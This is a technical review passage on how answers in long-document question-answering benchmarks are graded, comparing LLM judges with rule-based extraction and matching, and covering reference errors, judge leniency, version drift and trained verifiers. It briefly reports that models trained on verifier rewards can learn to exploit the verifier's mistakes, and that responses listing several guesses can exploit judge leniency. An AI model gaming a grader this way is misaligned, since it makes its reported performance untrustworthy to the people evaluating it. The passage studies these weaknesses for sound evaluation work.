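To estimate an error rate, auditors have to choose questions without regard to how any system answered them. *VL-DocIR* (2026), a benchmark for finding relevant pages in long documents, comes closer to this. Its auditors checked 800 entries drawn from all 24 combinations of source and evidence type, and found a problem in 54 (6.75%). The rate was 20% in the worst combination, so an overall rate can be much too low for some kinds of entry. Most of the problems involved the choice of evidence pages, so the figure doesn't apply to short reference answers, but the same design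 would work for them. If a random sample of 200 MMLongBench-Doc questions had errors in 10%, the true rate would probably be within about four points of that.

### Why a judge repeats the reference's errors

Even an LLM judge that handles wording perfectly will give wrong verdicts when the reference is wrong. Zhang's judge is instructed to treat the reference as correct and never sees the document. For the troubleshooting table, the original reference is 17 but the correct answer is 15. The judge therefore has to mark a system wrong if it answers 15, and it gives credit to a system that miscounts the wrapped lines and answers 17. Exact matching would give the same verdicts.

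Incomplete references penalize thorough systems. If the annotator listed three items and the document has four, a system that finds all four fails under the judge's rules for including an extra item. Questions wrongly marked unanswerable cause a similar problem. Veselka found one about how many survey respondents used the internet more than twice a month, even though the document contains the answer. A system that found the figure would lose credit for accuracy, and its F1 would fall as if it had invented the number.

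Comparing the two grading approaches won't reveal these errors, because both rely on the same reference. Human graders who see only the response and the reference will also miss them. Letting the judge read the document could expose some of them, but the judge might misread a page and reject a correct reference. Zhang rejected that option partly because a judge can't read every file reliably, particularly scanned documents with no text layer.

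Having people correct the references and then regrading the saved responses is safer. The *VL-DocIR* team did this with twelve saved sets of retrieval results after their audit. On a question-answering benchmark, regrading requires no new calls to the tested models, and with an extraction pipeline it requires no new extractions either, unless a question's wording has changed.

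## Having a language model judge the response

An LLM judge replaces the extractor and the matching rules with a single prompt. Rules that Ma and colleagues wrote as code, such as the 1% tolerance for decimals, have to be put into words in that prompt, and the judge may not always follow them. A benchmark designer has to choose what the judge reads, what kind of verdict it returns, which rules it applies and which model serves as the judge.

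### What the judge reads

Zhang gives the judge the full response in MMLongBench-Doc-V2, while Feng and colleagues give it only the text between the answer tags in DocScope. A judge with the full response can recognize implied answers, corrections and refusals that an extractor might lose, but it also has to work out which of several figures is the final answer. For mathematics problems, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives the judge both the full response and the extracted answer.

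*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately judges grade when they read only the boxed final answer and when they read the whole response. It contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics and science, with responses that averaged 4,553 tokens. Experts labeled each response. xVerify-9B-C, a model trained to check answers and one of the best judges, was right 89.1% of the time when it read only the boxed answer and 91.0% when it read the whole response. This suggests that reading a long response doesn't make a good judge less accurate and may help slightly.

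Both benchmarks withhold the document from the judge. Zhang argues that a judge can misread a document in ways that look like errors by the tested model. If a PDF contains only scanned images, or its text layer is cut short or garbled, the judge won't find the evidence and will wrongly report that the tested model invented its answer. A judge without the document can't make this mistake, and it can't replace the correct answer with its own. Withholding the document also saves money. The DocScope judge's prompt is roughly 500 tokens, and the benchmark's documents average 24,561 tokens of text, so including them would make each prompt about fifty times longer.

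The main drawback is that the judge repeats every error in the reference answers. It also can't check anything missing from the reference. If a response gives the right number of field sports and adds that the university won a national rugby title, the judge can't check that addition against the guidebook. And it can't match two names that only the document connects, such as a project's code name and its official title.

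Withholding the document from the judge still seems better for a benchmark with audited references, because a judge's misreadings of the document would vary from response to response and be much harder to find than a wrong reference. The reference is essential, because judges without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes.

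### Yes or no, or a graded score

DocScope and MMLongBench-Doc-V2 use a yes-or-no verdict, while *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a graded score. It prompts the judge twice, swapping the order of the reference and the response the second time. Each call returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. The scores are divided by 4 and averaged, so one partial and one exact match give 0.75.

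A judge could give a score of 0.75 to a list with a missing item or to a complete but vaguely worded answer, so the score alone doesn't show what was wrong. For a main accuracy figure, a yes-or-no verdict is easier to interpret and to compare with human labels.

Some judges can return a third verdict, such as "uncertain" in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), where it counts as not correct. This option would be more useful if a person reviewed the uncertain cases, since scoring them all as wrong lowers accuracy whenever the judge returns "uncertain" for a correct answer.

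### The nine DocScope rules

The DocScope judge receives the question, the reference answer and the tagged answer, along with nine rules. The examples in this table are illustrations and don't appear in the prompt:

| | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare meaning, not wording. | "Operating activities" matches "operations activities". |
| 2 | Ignore commas, currency symbols, capitals, punctuation and spacing. | 1358000 matches 1,358,000. |
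| 3 | Allow extra explanation, units and supporting values that don't contradict the reference. | "4, including rugby" matches 4. |
| 4 | Reject a different number, entity, category, date, percentage, ratio or calculated result. | "18-24 year olds" fails against "18-29 year olds". |
| 5 | Require every item of a list and reject incorrect extras. | "LinkedIn, SlideShare" fails if the reference also has Podcast. |
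| 6 | Reject a correct answer that comes with a false or contradictory statement. | "4, although the total is 6" fails against 4. |
| 7 | Be strict about names and labels. | "Risk Committee" fails against "Audit Committee". |
| 8 | Use only the question, the reference and the answer, with no outside knowledge. | The judge must apply a reference that it believes is out of date. |
| 9 | Accept a correct total if the question asks for one and the reference gives only the parts. | "5" matches "2 dogs and 3 cats". |

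These rules handle many of the cases that edit distance gets wrong, including opposites, wrong digits and paraphrases, but they leave a few gaps. For example, a judge that ignores currency symbols could accept €1,607 million for $1,607 million, although a sensible judge would probably treat the two as different.

The prompt also sets no tolerance for rounding. A judge that followed it literally would reject 17.86 for the interest coverage ratio because the reference is 17.85. The grading prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so it would also rule out 17.86. A benchmark with calculated answers should specify how large a difference the judge can accept.

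The ban on false statements is hard to enforce without the document. The judge can recognize a statement that contradicts the reference, but it can check other claims only with outside knowledge, which the prompt forbids. The ban on outside knowledge is too broad if the judge takes it literally, because the judge needs such knowledge to see that "IBM" and "International Business Machines" are the same company. A clearer instruction would allow general knowledge about language and names but forbid the judge from answering the question on its own.

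None of the rules covers refusals. The tested model must write "Unanswerable" between the tags when the document has no answer, so the judge only compares two short strings.

### The MMLongBench-Doc-V2 metric

Zhang's judge allows differences in wording, capitalization, units, separators, list order and surrounding prose. It must reject a different value or a list with missing or extra items. Because it reads full responses, it must also reject a refusal to answer an answerable question and a long list of guesses that happens to include the reference answer.

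Letting units vary is reasonable if it lets "5" match "5 km" or 2 hours match 120 minutes. But a judge that applies this too loosely could also match 30 mm with 30 m, as LongDocURL's code does. Ignoring list order has the same drawback as MMLongBench-Doc's sorting, since the steps of a procedure could be accepted in the wrong order.

Zhang fixes settings such as the amount of reasoning the judge does and the format of its output. Zhang doesn't name the default model in the paper, but users can substitute another to see how much the scores depend on the judge. Zhang warns that the new scores aren't comparable with those from the original benchmark, because the same system will usually score higher.

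### Three responses under both sets of rules

A paraphrase is the easiest case for a language model to judge. If the response to the campus hospital question is "Head to the department where you signed up", and the reference is "Go to the medical department you registered at" with three examples, the edit similarity between them is far below the threshold. Both judges should still accept the response because it gives the same instruction. The only risk is that the DocScope judge might treat the three examples as required items.

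Implicit answers are harder to judge. If the field sports response appeared between DocScope's tags, the judge would have to compare the number 4 with "several types" and four names. The prompt covers the case where the reference lists parts and the answer gives a total, but not the reverse. Comparing by meaning favours accepting the response, though it remains a close call under Zhang's rules. One more sentence in either prompt could settle how to grade such answers.

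The two designs differ most when a response contains the correct value but gives a different final answer. On the question about an absolute percentage drop, GPT-4o calculated 2.3, the correct answer, then gave 3.1% as its final answer. In DocScope, only "3.1%" would appear between the tags, so the judge would reject it without seeing 2.3. Zhang's judge receives both figures and has to identify which one is final. Li and colleagues told their annotators to mark such responses wrong, and a prompt for judging full responses should include the same instruction.

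### The verdict format

The DocScope judge returns a true-or-false verdict followed by a one-sentence reason, in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Language models write text in order, so a judge that doesn't reason beforehand chooses its verdict before it writes the reason. If the reason came first, the judge could count the sports or compare two lists before deciding.

If a language model gives its verdict in ordinary text, the grading program may not be able to read it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare pairs of answers this way, and the program couldn't read about 24% of the verdicts. Ayyagari then used a setting that forces the model to return one of the allowed values. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses the same kind of setting for its yes-or-no verdicts.

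A tight output limit can also prevent the judge from returning a verdict. With a limit of eight tokens, the Qwen3 judges that Li and colleagues tested never returned a valid verdict, because these models reason before they answer. With about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B was right 91.1% of the time.

Asking a judge model to reason step by step doesn't always make it more accurate. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o. On 6,122 responses, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% and the cost from $13.09 to $20.15. On another 6,468 responses, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.9%.

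A program also needs a rule for verdicts it can't parse. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* records them as "not attempted", which treats the grader's failure as a refusal by the tested model. On MMLongBench-Doc, that rule could give a system credit on an unanswerable question. It is safer to call the judge again and report any remaining failures separately.

### Choosing a judge and what it costs

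Feng and colleagues estimated the cost of each of their five candidate judges from the prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models:

| Judge | Cost per question | Cost for 1,124 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.00005 | $0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | $0.0009 | $1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.0015 | $1.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.0038 | $4.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.0041 | $4.62 |

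The most expensive judge cost about 76 times as much as the cheapest, but all five agreed with human labels on at least 96% of answers. Feng and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-Plus, which agreed most often. Even the most expensive judge cost little compared with having a tested model read 273 long documents.

A full response of 1,000 tokens would roughly triple the length of the DocScope prompt. In the test by Chen, Yu and colleagues, having GPT-4o judge full responses without step-by-step reasoning cost about $0.002 per response.

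Judging several items in one call saves money but can lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues tried this on a different task, checking whether a model's stated facts matched the evidence. Batching cut the cost per question by 28%, but Cohen's kappa with human labels fell from 0.88 to 0.83. They suspect the items in a batch interfered with one another. For short answers, where a whole run costs about a dollar, separate calls are worth the extra money.

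### Leniency and persuasion

General-purpose judges tend to accept too many wrong responses. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93.7% of the correct responses, compared with 85.5% for the purpose-trained xVerify-8B-I, but Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy was lower, at 83.5% against 90.0%. Since about 55% of the responses were wrong, these figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones and xVerify-8B-I about 6%. The exact gap is uncertain because Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of correct responses fell to 75.9% when Li and colleagues raised the output limit, which is strange for a model that normally replies with just a verdict.

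Fluent writing may contribute to this leniency. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had experts review 5,000 automatically graded responses and group the grading errors by cause. One cause was that judges penalize conceptual errors too lightly when a response is well written. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

LLM judges are also weak on partly correct answers, especially when they have to compare several items. Liu and colleagues compared their own 7-billion-parameter judge with general models. On answers that consist of a sequence, none of the general models reached 40% on an F1 score that measures how well a judge identifies correct responses. The test contained only cases on which automatic graders had already disagreed, so the result exaggerates the problem for ordinary lists. It still suggests that judging each item separately is safer than judging a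 whole list in one call.

A response that lists several guesses can exploit the same leniency. Zhang's prompt tells the judge to reject such lists, and the judge in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) must mark a response incorrect if it gives several possible answers without choosing one. A hedged answer such as "probably 4" is different because it still commits to one answer. Zhang doesn't report how reliably the judge follows the rule against lists of guesses.

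Long explanations can mislead a judge that has no reference to check them against. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether 316 responses to reasoning problems, averaging about 3,050 tokens each, had reached the correct answer. Without a reference, GPT-4o-mini was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the reference raised its accuracy to 80% and GPT-5.2's from 71% to 82%. The remaining errors may come from persuasive explanations or from the difficulty of comparing answers.

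Chen, Dong and colleagues also tried adding a rubric to the reference. This lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 7.9 points in six judge set-ups using Qwen, OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Their rubrics may have shifted focus from the final answer, so the result doesn't show that rules about equivalence lower accuracy, but it is a good reason to test a long prompt against a short one.

### When the judge believes the reference is wrong

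In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. They took questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. Thirteen judges then graded one response that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. A judge that followed its instructions would accept the response matching the new reference and reject the other, and guessing would be right half the time.

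When randomly chosen answers replaced the reference answers to science exam questions, GPT-4o's judging accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most errors across judges were rejections of responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 85.2% with reasoning and to 49.3% without it.

A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on the same science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Telling a judge with this weakness not to use outside knowledge, as DocScope does, may therefore not be enough.

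The effect is probably smaller for most document questions. Many of the replacements were absurd, and judges followed plausible ones more often. The effect was also weaker when the judge was less likely to have a firm answer of its own, and few models will have one for a company's interest coverage ratio. The risk is greater when a document contradicts common knowledge. If an old textbook lists nine planets, a judge might reject "nine" even though it matches the reference. A judge could also occasionally accept a correct response despite a faulty reference, but only on subjects where its own answer is right, which would make scores harder to interpret.

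### Numbers and units

Judges make more mistakes on mathematical answers than on names and short facts. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, which again used disputed cases, GPT-4o correctly judged 63.9% of mathematics responses and 79.8% of knowledge responses. On the more ordinary responses that Chen, Yu and colleagues collected, GPT-4o scored about 96% on both mathematics and short answers. A weaker judge, CompassJudger-1-32B, scored 84.3% on mathematics and 96.1% on short answers.

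Much of this difficulty comes from formulas that look different but are equal. Document answers are usually plain figures, so a strong judge should make fewer errors on them. Its errors will probably involve signs, scales and conversions, such as treating $1.6 million and $1.6 billion as the same amount. Good test cases for a judge would include pairs of answers that differ only in one of these.

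### Related models and changing verdicts

Judges may also favour models from their own family. Chen, Yu and colleagues cite this as a known problem but don't measure it. DocScope could be affected because its judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, is one of eight Qwen models among the 18 general models tested. A short reference answer leaves little room for favouritism in clear cases, but favouritism in close cases could still add up across the benchmark.

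The choice of judge can affect rankings. Ayyagari tested 15 expected results between pairs of models, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held up every time Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but only eight held up under every judge. The judges compared open-ended answers without a reference, which leaves much more room for disagreement than checking a short answer does.

Updating a judge model can change its standards too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Gemma version was stricter on a set of test cases but not clearly so on other proposals. The new Mistral version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments still varied between proposals.

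Studies of commercial judges also found large shifts between versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on five papers at most. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates in essay scoring and found that some judges agreed more with human scores afterward and others less.

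Reviewing papers and scoring essays depend heavily on the judge's own standards, so these shifts are probably larger than any in checking short answers. They still show that a newer judge needs to be checked before it replaces an older one.

Pinning the version prevents this drift but doesn't make verdicts fully repeatable. Ayyagari ran pinned judges ten times on identical inputs, with the randomness setting at zero. On one benchmark of paired answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Providers can also withdraw a pinned model, as happened to an older Gemini version during the study. An open model avoids that risk because anyone can keep a copy.

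### Purpose-trained verifiers

Researchers can train a small model solely to compare responses with references, instead of prompting a general one. Chen, Yu and colleagues trained 14 such models, called xVerify, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They collected responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and people checked the difficult training examples and every test example. The researchers also rewrote answers in many equivalent forms, bringing the training set to 43,204 examples.

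The trained xVerify models read the full response and return "correct" or "incorrect". On the second test set, which used datasets absent from training, the 3-billion-parameter version was right 96.2% of the time, the same as GPT-4o. On short answers, the type closest to document questions, xVerify scored 97.6% and GPT-4o 97.5%. xVerify's main advantages over GPT-4o are therefore that it is small, cheap to run and easy to keep unchanged.

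CompassVerifier, the judge from Liu and colleagues, adds a third label, "invalid", for refusals and responses that are cut off or repetitive. The researchers started with more than 1.3 million responses and removed those on which automatic graders agreed. Experts labelled the disputed cases, most of which went into the test set. CompassVerifier's accuracy ranged from 85.0% with 3 billion parameters to 90.8% with 32 billion, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 80.8% for an 8-billion-parameter xVerify.

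This comparison somewhat favours CompassVerifier. Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3, which are among its competitors, also selected the disputed cases, so the test concentrates on questions they found difficult. On a separate benchmark less likely to have this bias, the largest CompassVerifier still scored 89.7%, against 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

Trained verifiers can be inflexible. When Liu and colleagues switched to the separate benchmark's own prompt, CompassVerifier lost about three points, and xVerify couldn't follow the instructions at all. A document benchmark might need to add rules about refusals, rounding or ordered lists, which a general model is more likely to follow. CompassVerifier's "invalid" label is also a problem, because it would cover correct refusals.

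Developers also use verifiers to reward models during training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that models trained this way can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

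## How well each approach agrees with human graders

Feng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two approaches on long documents. They sampled 150 items from DocScope and had people mark each answer right or wrong. They then graded the same items with five LLM judges and with their own reproduction of the MMLongBench-Doc method. The LLM judges agreed with the human graders 96% to 97% of the time, while the reproduction agreed with them 80% of the time.

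| Grader | Generalized accuracy | AUROC | Gain in AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced MMLongBench-Doc method | 0.800 | 0.826 | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.135 | 0.000022 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.141 | 0.000013 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.144 | 0.000011 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.141 | 0.000011 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.150 | 0.000002 |

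For the judges, generalized accuracy is simply the share of verdicts that match the human ones. The p-values come from DeLong tests, which compare two AUROC values measured on the same items. They show that luck in the choice of items can't plausibly explain the gap between the reproduced method and any of the judges. (The gains don't all equal the differences between the AUROC values because Feng and colleagues calculated them on "corresponding paired samples", probably leaving out a few items that lacked a verdict.)

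The human labels are a good standard for this task because people rarely disagree about whether two short answers match. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement among annotators and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was only 0.61 when annotators checked a model's stated facts against the evidence, and 0.53 when they decided whether a model had marked the right region of a page.

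### What AUROC measures

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Let $h$ be the share of correct responses that the grader accepts and $r$ the share of wrong responses that it rejects. A yes-or-no grader puts the pair in the right order with probability $hr$. It produces a tie if it accepts both, with probability $h(1-r)$, or rejects both, with probability $(1-h)r$. Therefore

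$$\text{AUROC} = hr + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(1-r) + (1-h)r\right] = \frac{h+r}{2}.$$

For a yes-or-no grader, AUROC is the average of two rates: the share of correct responses it accepts and the share of wrong responses it rejects. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't increase when a grader simply favours the more common verdict. If 90% of the responses in a sample are correct, a grader that accepts everything has an accuracy of 0.90 but an AUROC of 0.50.

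If a grader has the same error rates for two systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $h + r - 1$, which equals $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$. A true gap of ten points would appear as about 9.5 points with the best judge and about 6.5 with the reproduced method. Feng and colleagues don't say which models produced the 150 responses, so we can't tell from their results whether error rates differ between systems.

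They don't report $h$ and $r$ separately either, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed with people on 4% of items and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so chance disagreement must have been about 50%, which implies that roughly half of the sampled responses were correct. If all of the reproduced method's errors were false negatives, it rejected about 30 of 75 correct responses, or 40%. If the errors were evenly divided, it misjudged about 20% of the correct responses and 20% of the incorrect ones.

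In a balanced sample, the accuracy and AUROC of a yes-or-no grader should be almost equal, as they are for all five judges. The larger difference for the reproduced method (0.800 against 0.826) probably means it gave some answers partial credit. If so, its AUROC is not exactly the average of two hit rates, so the estimate of 6.5 points is approximate.

### Five judges too close to rank

Qwen3.6-Plus, the highest-scoring judge, agreed with people on about 146 of the 150 items, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lowest-scoring, agreed on 144. The 95% confidence intervals for their agreement rates are about 0.93 to 0.99 and 0.92 to 0.98, so a difference of two items is too small to show that one judge is better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be just as accurate, and it costs about a seventeenth as much per question.

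The interval for the reproduced method, 0.73 to 0.86, lies below all of these, so the test is large enough to distinguish the judges from that method but not from one another.

A judge may also be unable to do much better than 0.973 with these labels. Feng and colleagues report a "majority agreement rate" of 0.9733 among the annotators. If this is how often an individual annotator agreed with the majority, the best judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and some of its four apparent errors could be debatable.

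The judges' measured agreement with human graders may be slightly too high for two reasons. Picking the highest of five scores from one sample favours a judge that scored well on it by chance. Feng and colleagues also describe their judge as "calibrated" through this study, and if they adjusted its prompt after seeing these items, its agreement on new items would probably be lower. Neither effect is likely to explain much of a 16-point gap.

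### What each grader read

The judge used by Feng and colleagues read only the tagged answer, so it didn't have to handle the long explanations and implicit answers that they criticize extraction for failing on. Their result is strong evidence for judging a marked answer, but it doesn't measure end-to-end judging, where the judge must also find the final answer in the response.

The text between the tags can still be hard to match by rule. DocScope's instructions call for a concise answer, but their example is a full sentence with two revenue figures, two years and a growth rate. If the reference were "$5.2 billion", an LLM judge could recognize that the sentence agrees with it, but a rule would first need an extractor to pick the right number out of five.

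The reproduced method uses GPT-4o to extract the final answer from the "model response", which probably means the full response. A full response contains many irrelevant numbers, because DocScope requires a citation with a page number and four coordinates after every factual statement. But it should also end with the tagged answer, which makes extraction easier than it was on MMLongBench-Doc. If GPT-4o instead received only the tagged answer, it had very little to do, and most of the 20% disagreement must have arisen in the matching step.

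### Which version of the method ran

Feng and colleagues describe a different matching step from the one that Ma and colleagues published in 2024:

| Answer format | Published rules, 2024 | Method described with DocScope |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | exact equality | a language model decides whether the answers match |
| Float | 1% tolerance | a language model decides whether the answers match |
| String | exact match or edit similarity | a language model decides whether the answers match |
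| List | 0 if the lengths differ, otherwise the lowest item score | a special prompt and F1-style matching |

The DocScope paper doesn't make clear which version of the code Feng and colleagues ran. They may have used the original and described it inaccurately, or used a later or modified version. The 0.800 would mean something very different in each case.

If the experiment applied the fixed rules, it compares answer extraction and rule-based matching with an LLM judge, as it appears to. The weaknesses of edit similarity, exact date matching and strict list-length requirements would then explain many of the errors.

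If the described version ran, a language model graded most answers under both methods. The comparison would then be between two ways of using a judge, one of which adds an extractor and a separate list score, and would provide little evidence about rules for numbers and text. An agreement rate of only 80% would also be surprising, because GPT-4o judged short answers correctly about 97% of the time in the xVerify tests. Errors on lists couldn't easily explain the gap. If lists were as common as in MMLongBench-Doc, they would make up about 25 of the 150 items, and the method would have had to misgrade nearly all of them for lists to account for most of its 30 errors.

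The size of the gap therefore suggests that the original rules or a fault in the reproduction caused it, but this is only an inference. The released grading code and the 150 individual verdicts could settle the question. Until then, 80% is the agreement rate of one reproduction on DocScope and shouldn't be taken as the rate for extraction pipelines in general.

A breakdown by answer type would help for the same reason. Feng and colleagues don't provide one, so the reproduced method could have been nearly perfect on integers and poor on everything else. If so, that would be a reason to replace only some of the rules.

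### The 2024 check on MMLongBench-Doc

Ma and colleagues found much better agreement when they checked their pipeline by hand. It agreed with them on 94 of 100 GPT-4o responses and 96 of 100 Gemini 1.5 Pro responses, counting both extraction and matching errors as disagreements.

Chance doesn't explain the difference between GPT-4o's disagreement rate and the reproduced method's rate on DocScope, even though the samples are small. The 95% interval is about 3% to 12% for GPT-4o and 14% to 27% for the reproduced method. Zhou and colleagues' later hand check also found only six disagreements in 100, so the low rate isn't limited to the benchmark's creators or to 2024.

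One reason is that fewer responses in the 2024 check were correct, so the pipeline had fewer to reject wrongly. If all ten disagreements were false negatives and the samples matched the models' overall scores (42.8% for GPT-4o and 28.2% for Gemini), the pipeline rejected 12% to 14% of each model's correct responses. That is much higher than 4% or 6%, though still well below the 40% that the same assumption gives for DocScope.

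Refusals also made the 2024 responses easier to grade. About half of Gemini's credit on MMLongBench-Doc came from refusals. Unanswerable questions are a third as common in DocScope, so the grader has to compare the content of a larger share of answers with the reference.

DocScope's answers are probably also harder to match. Its reference answers average 5.3 tokens, while MMLongBench-Doc's average 2.8. Ma and colleagues don't state the unit for the 2.8 figure, and if it is words, the true difference is smaller. Longer references leave more room for paraphrase, which edit similarity handles badly. Feng and colleagues show that the two benchmarks' questions are similar in meaning, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the average question embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). But of two questions on the same subject, one can have a one-digit answer and the other a full sentence,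 so the answers may not be equally easy to grade.

Response length is a less convincing explanation. The 2024 models could write up to 1,024 tokens and were told to be concise, whereas models in DocScope can write up to 16,384 tokens and are told to give detailed reasoning. Longer responses normally make extraction harder, but DocScope's answer tags should offset much of this. Length would matter more if the reproduction removed the tags or if models often left them out.

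The two descriptions of the matching step suggest that the code may also differ. A reproduction has to assign a format to each DocScope answer before choosing a matching rule, and mistakes in assigning formats would be counted as errors of the method.

Finally, the human graders worked under different conditions in the two studies. Ma and colleagues graded their own pipeline's output and don't report whether they could see its verdicts, which might have influenced close calls. DocScope followed better practice by using several annotators per item and measuring their agreement. But both teams were testing a method they had designed or adopted, and each found that its method worked well.

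The mix of answers and the code seem the most likely main causes, with the larger share of correct responses adding to the effect. For a strong current model on MMLongBench-Doc, the original pipeline probably agrees with people less than 94% of the time, because it has more correct responses to reject. If it rejected 13% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 70%, and the pipeline would agree with people on about 90% of the model's responses.

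### Verifiers for mathematics and science

Tests of the verifiers that provide rewards during model training are far larger than the document studies, but most of them use labels from a language model.

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two verifiers on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The rule-based verifier, built on Hugging Face's Math-Verify software, accepted only 22.2% of them, while a trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 78.7%. The rule-based verifier's misses were most common among lists and strings. It also rejected some multiple-choice answers because the model being graded gave the text of an option instead of its letter.

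This result favours the trained verifier in two ways. Gemini produced both the test labels and the annotations that Ma, Liu and colleagues used to train the verifier, so the verifier had learned to imitate the model whose labels were used to score it. The test also contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, so it measured false negatives but not false positives, and a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

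The 22.2% also reflects rules for mathematics more than rules for documents. In one example, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the mathematics rules rejected a sentence that gave the two pressures as 30.0 torr and 26.32 torr. A document pipeline would first extract a list of the two pressures, which the MMLongBench-Doc rules would score at 0.90 because "26.32 torr" is one edit away from "26.3 torr". In another example, the reference is "4.9 J" and the answer is "4.9 N·m". These units are equivalent for work done, but a document rule that doesn't encode this equivalence would still handle them poorly.

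Huang and colleagues provide better evidence because they checked their labels against human labels. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o labelled each one by comparing its answer with the reference answer. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a general science dataset. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with theirs (average kappa 0.93).

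The table covers responses from one strong reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Precision is the share of accepted responses that were correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepted. Each figure is a simple average over the four mathematics datasets.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's mathematics rules | 99.5% | 92.9% |
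| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a judge | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, prompted as a judge | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| General-Reasoner's verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.1% | 97.2% |

The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, and their recall was about the same as that of a prompted 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest prompted judge was much worse than the rules. A small language model is therefore not necessarily a better grader of mathematical answers. However, the prompted models were at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues showed them only the two answers, while the trained verifiers also saw the question. A judge needs the question to know, for example, that 45° and π/4 describe the same angle.

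General-Reasoner's verifier had the highest recall here even though the labels came from GPT-4o rather than Gemini. This makes it less likely that its advantage over rules in the earlier test came only from copying Gemini's judgments.

In the same study, the rules' recall fell as the tested models became stronger, apparently because strong models solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. Recall was also much lower outside mathematics. On general science questions from the collection that Ma, Liu and colleagues built, three sets of rules accepted 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct responses, although at least 98% of the responses they accepted were correct.

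The 47% is the recall of Hugging Face's rules, the same software that had 22.2% recall in General-Reasoner. The two tests used different responses and different labelling models. A single agreement figure for "rule-based grading" is therefore not very meaningful without a description of the answers.

The high precision may not carry over to documents either. Mathematics rules accept an answer only if it equals the reference, whereas edit similarity gives substantial credit to some wrong answers, such as "increase" for "decrease".

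### Answers from reading passages

The closest human-labelled evidence outside long documents comes from Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They used four datasets in which the answer to each question comes from a supplied passage. Eight open models answered the questions, and two of the researchers labelled 1,288 of the answers, with one person assigned to each. The table gives the correlation between these labels and each automatic grader, averaged over the models:

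| Grader | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Word-overlap F1, with a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

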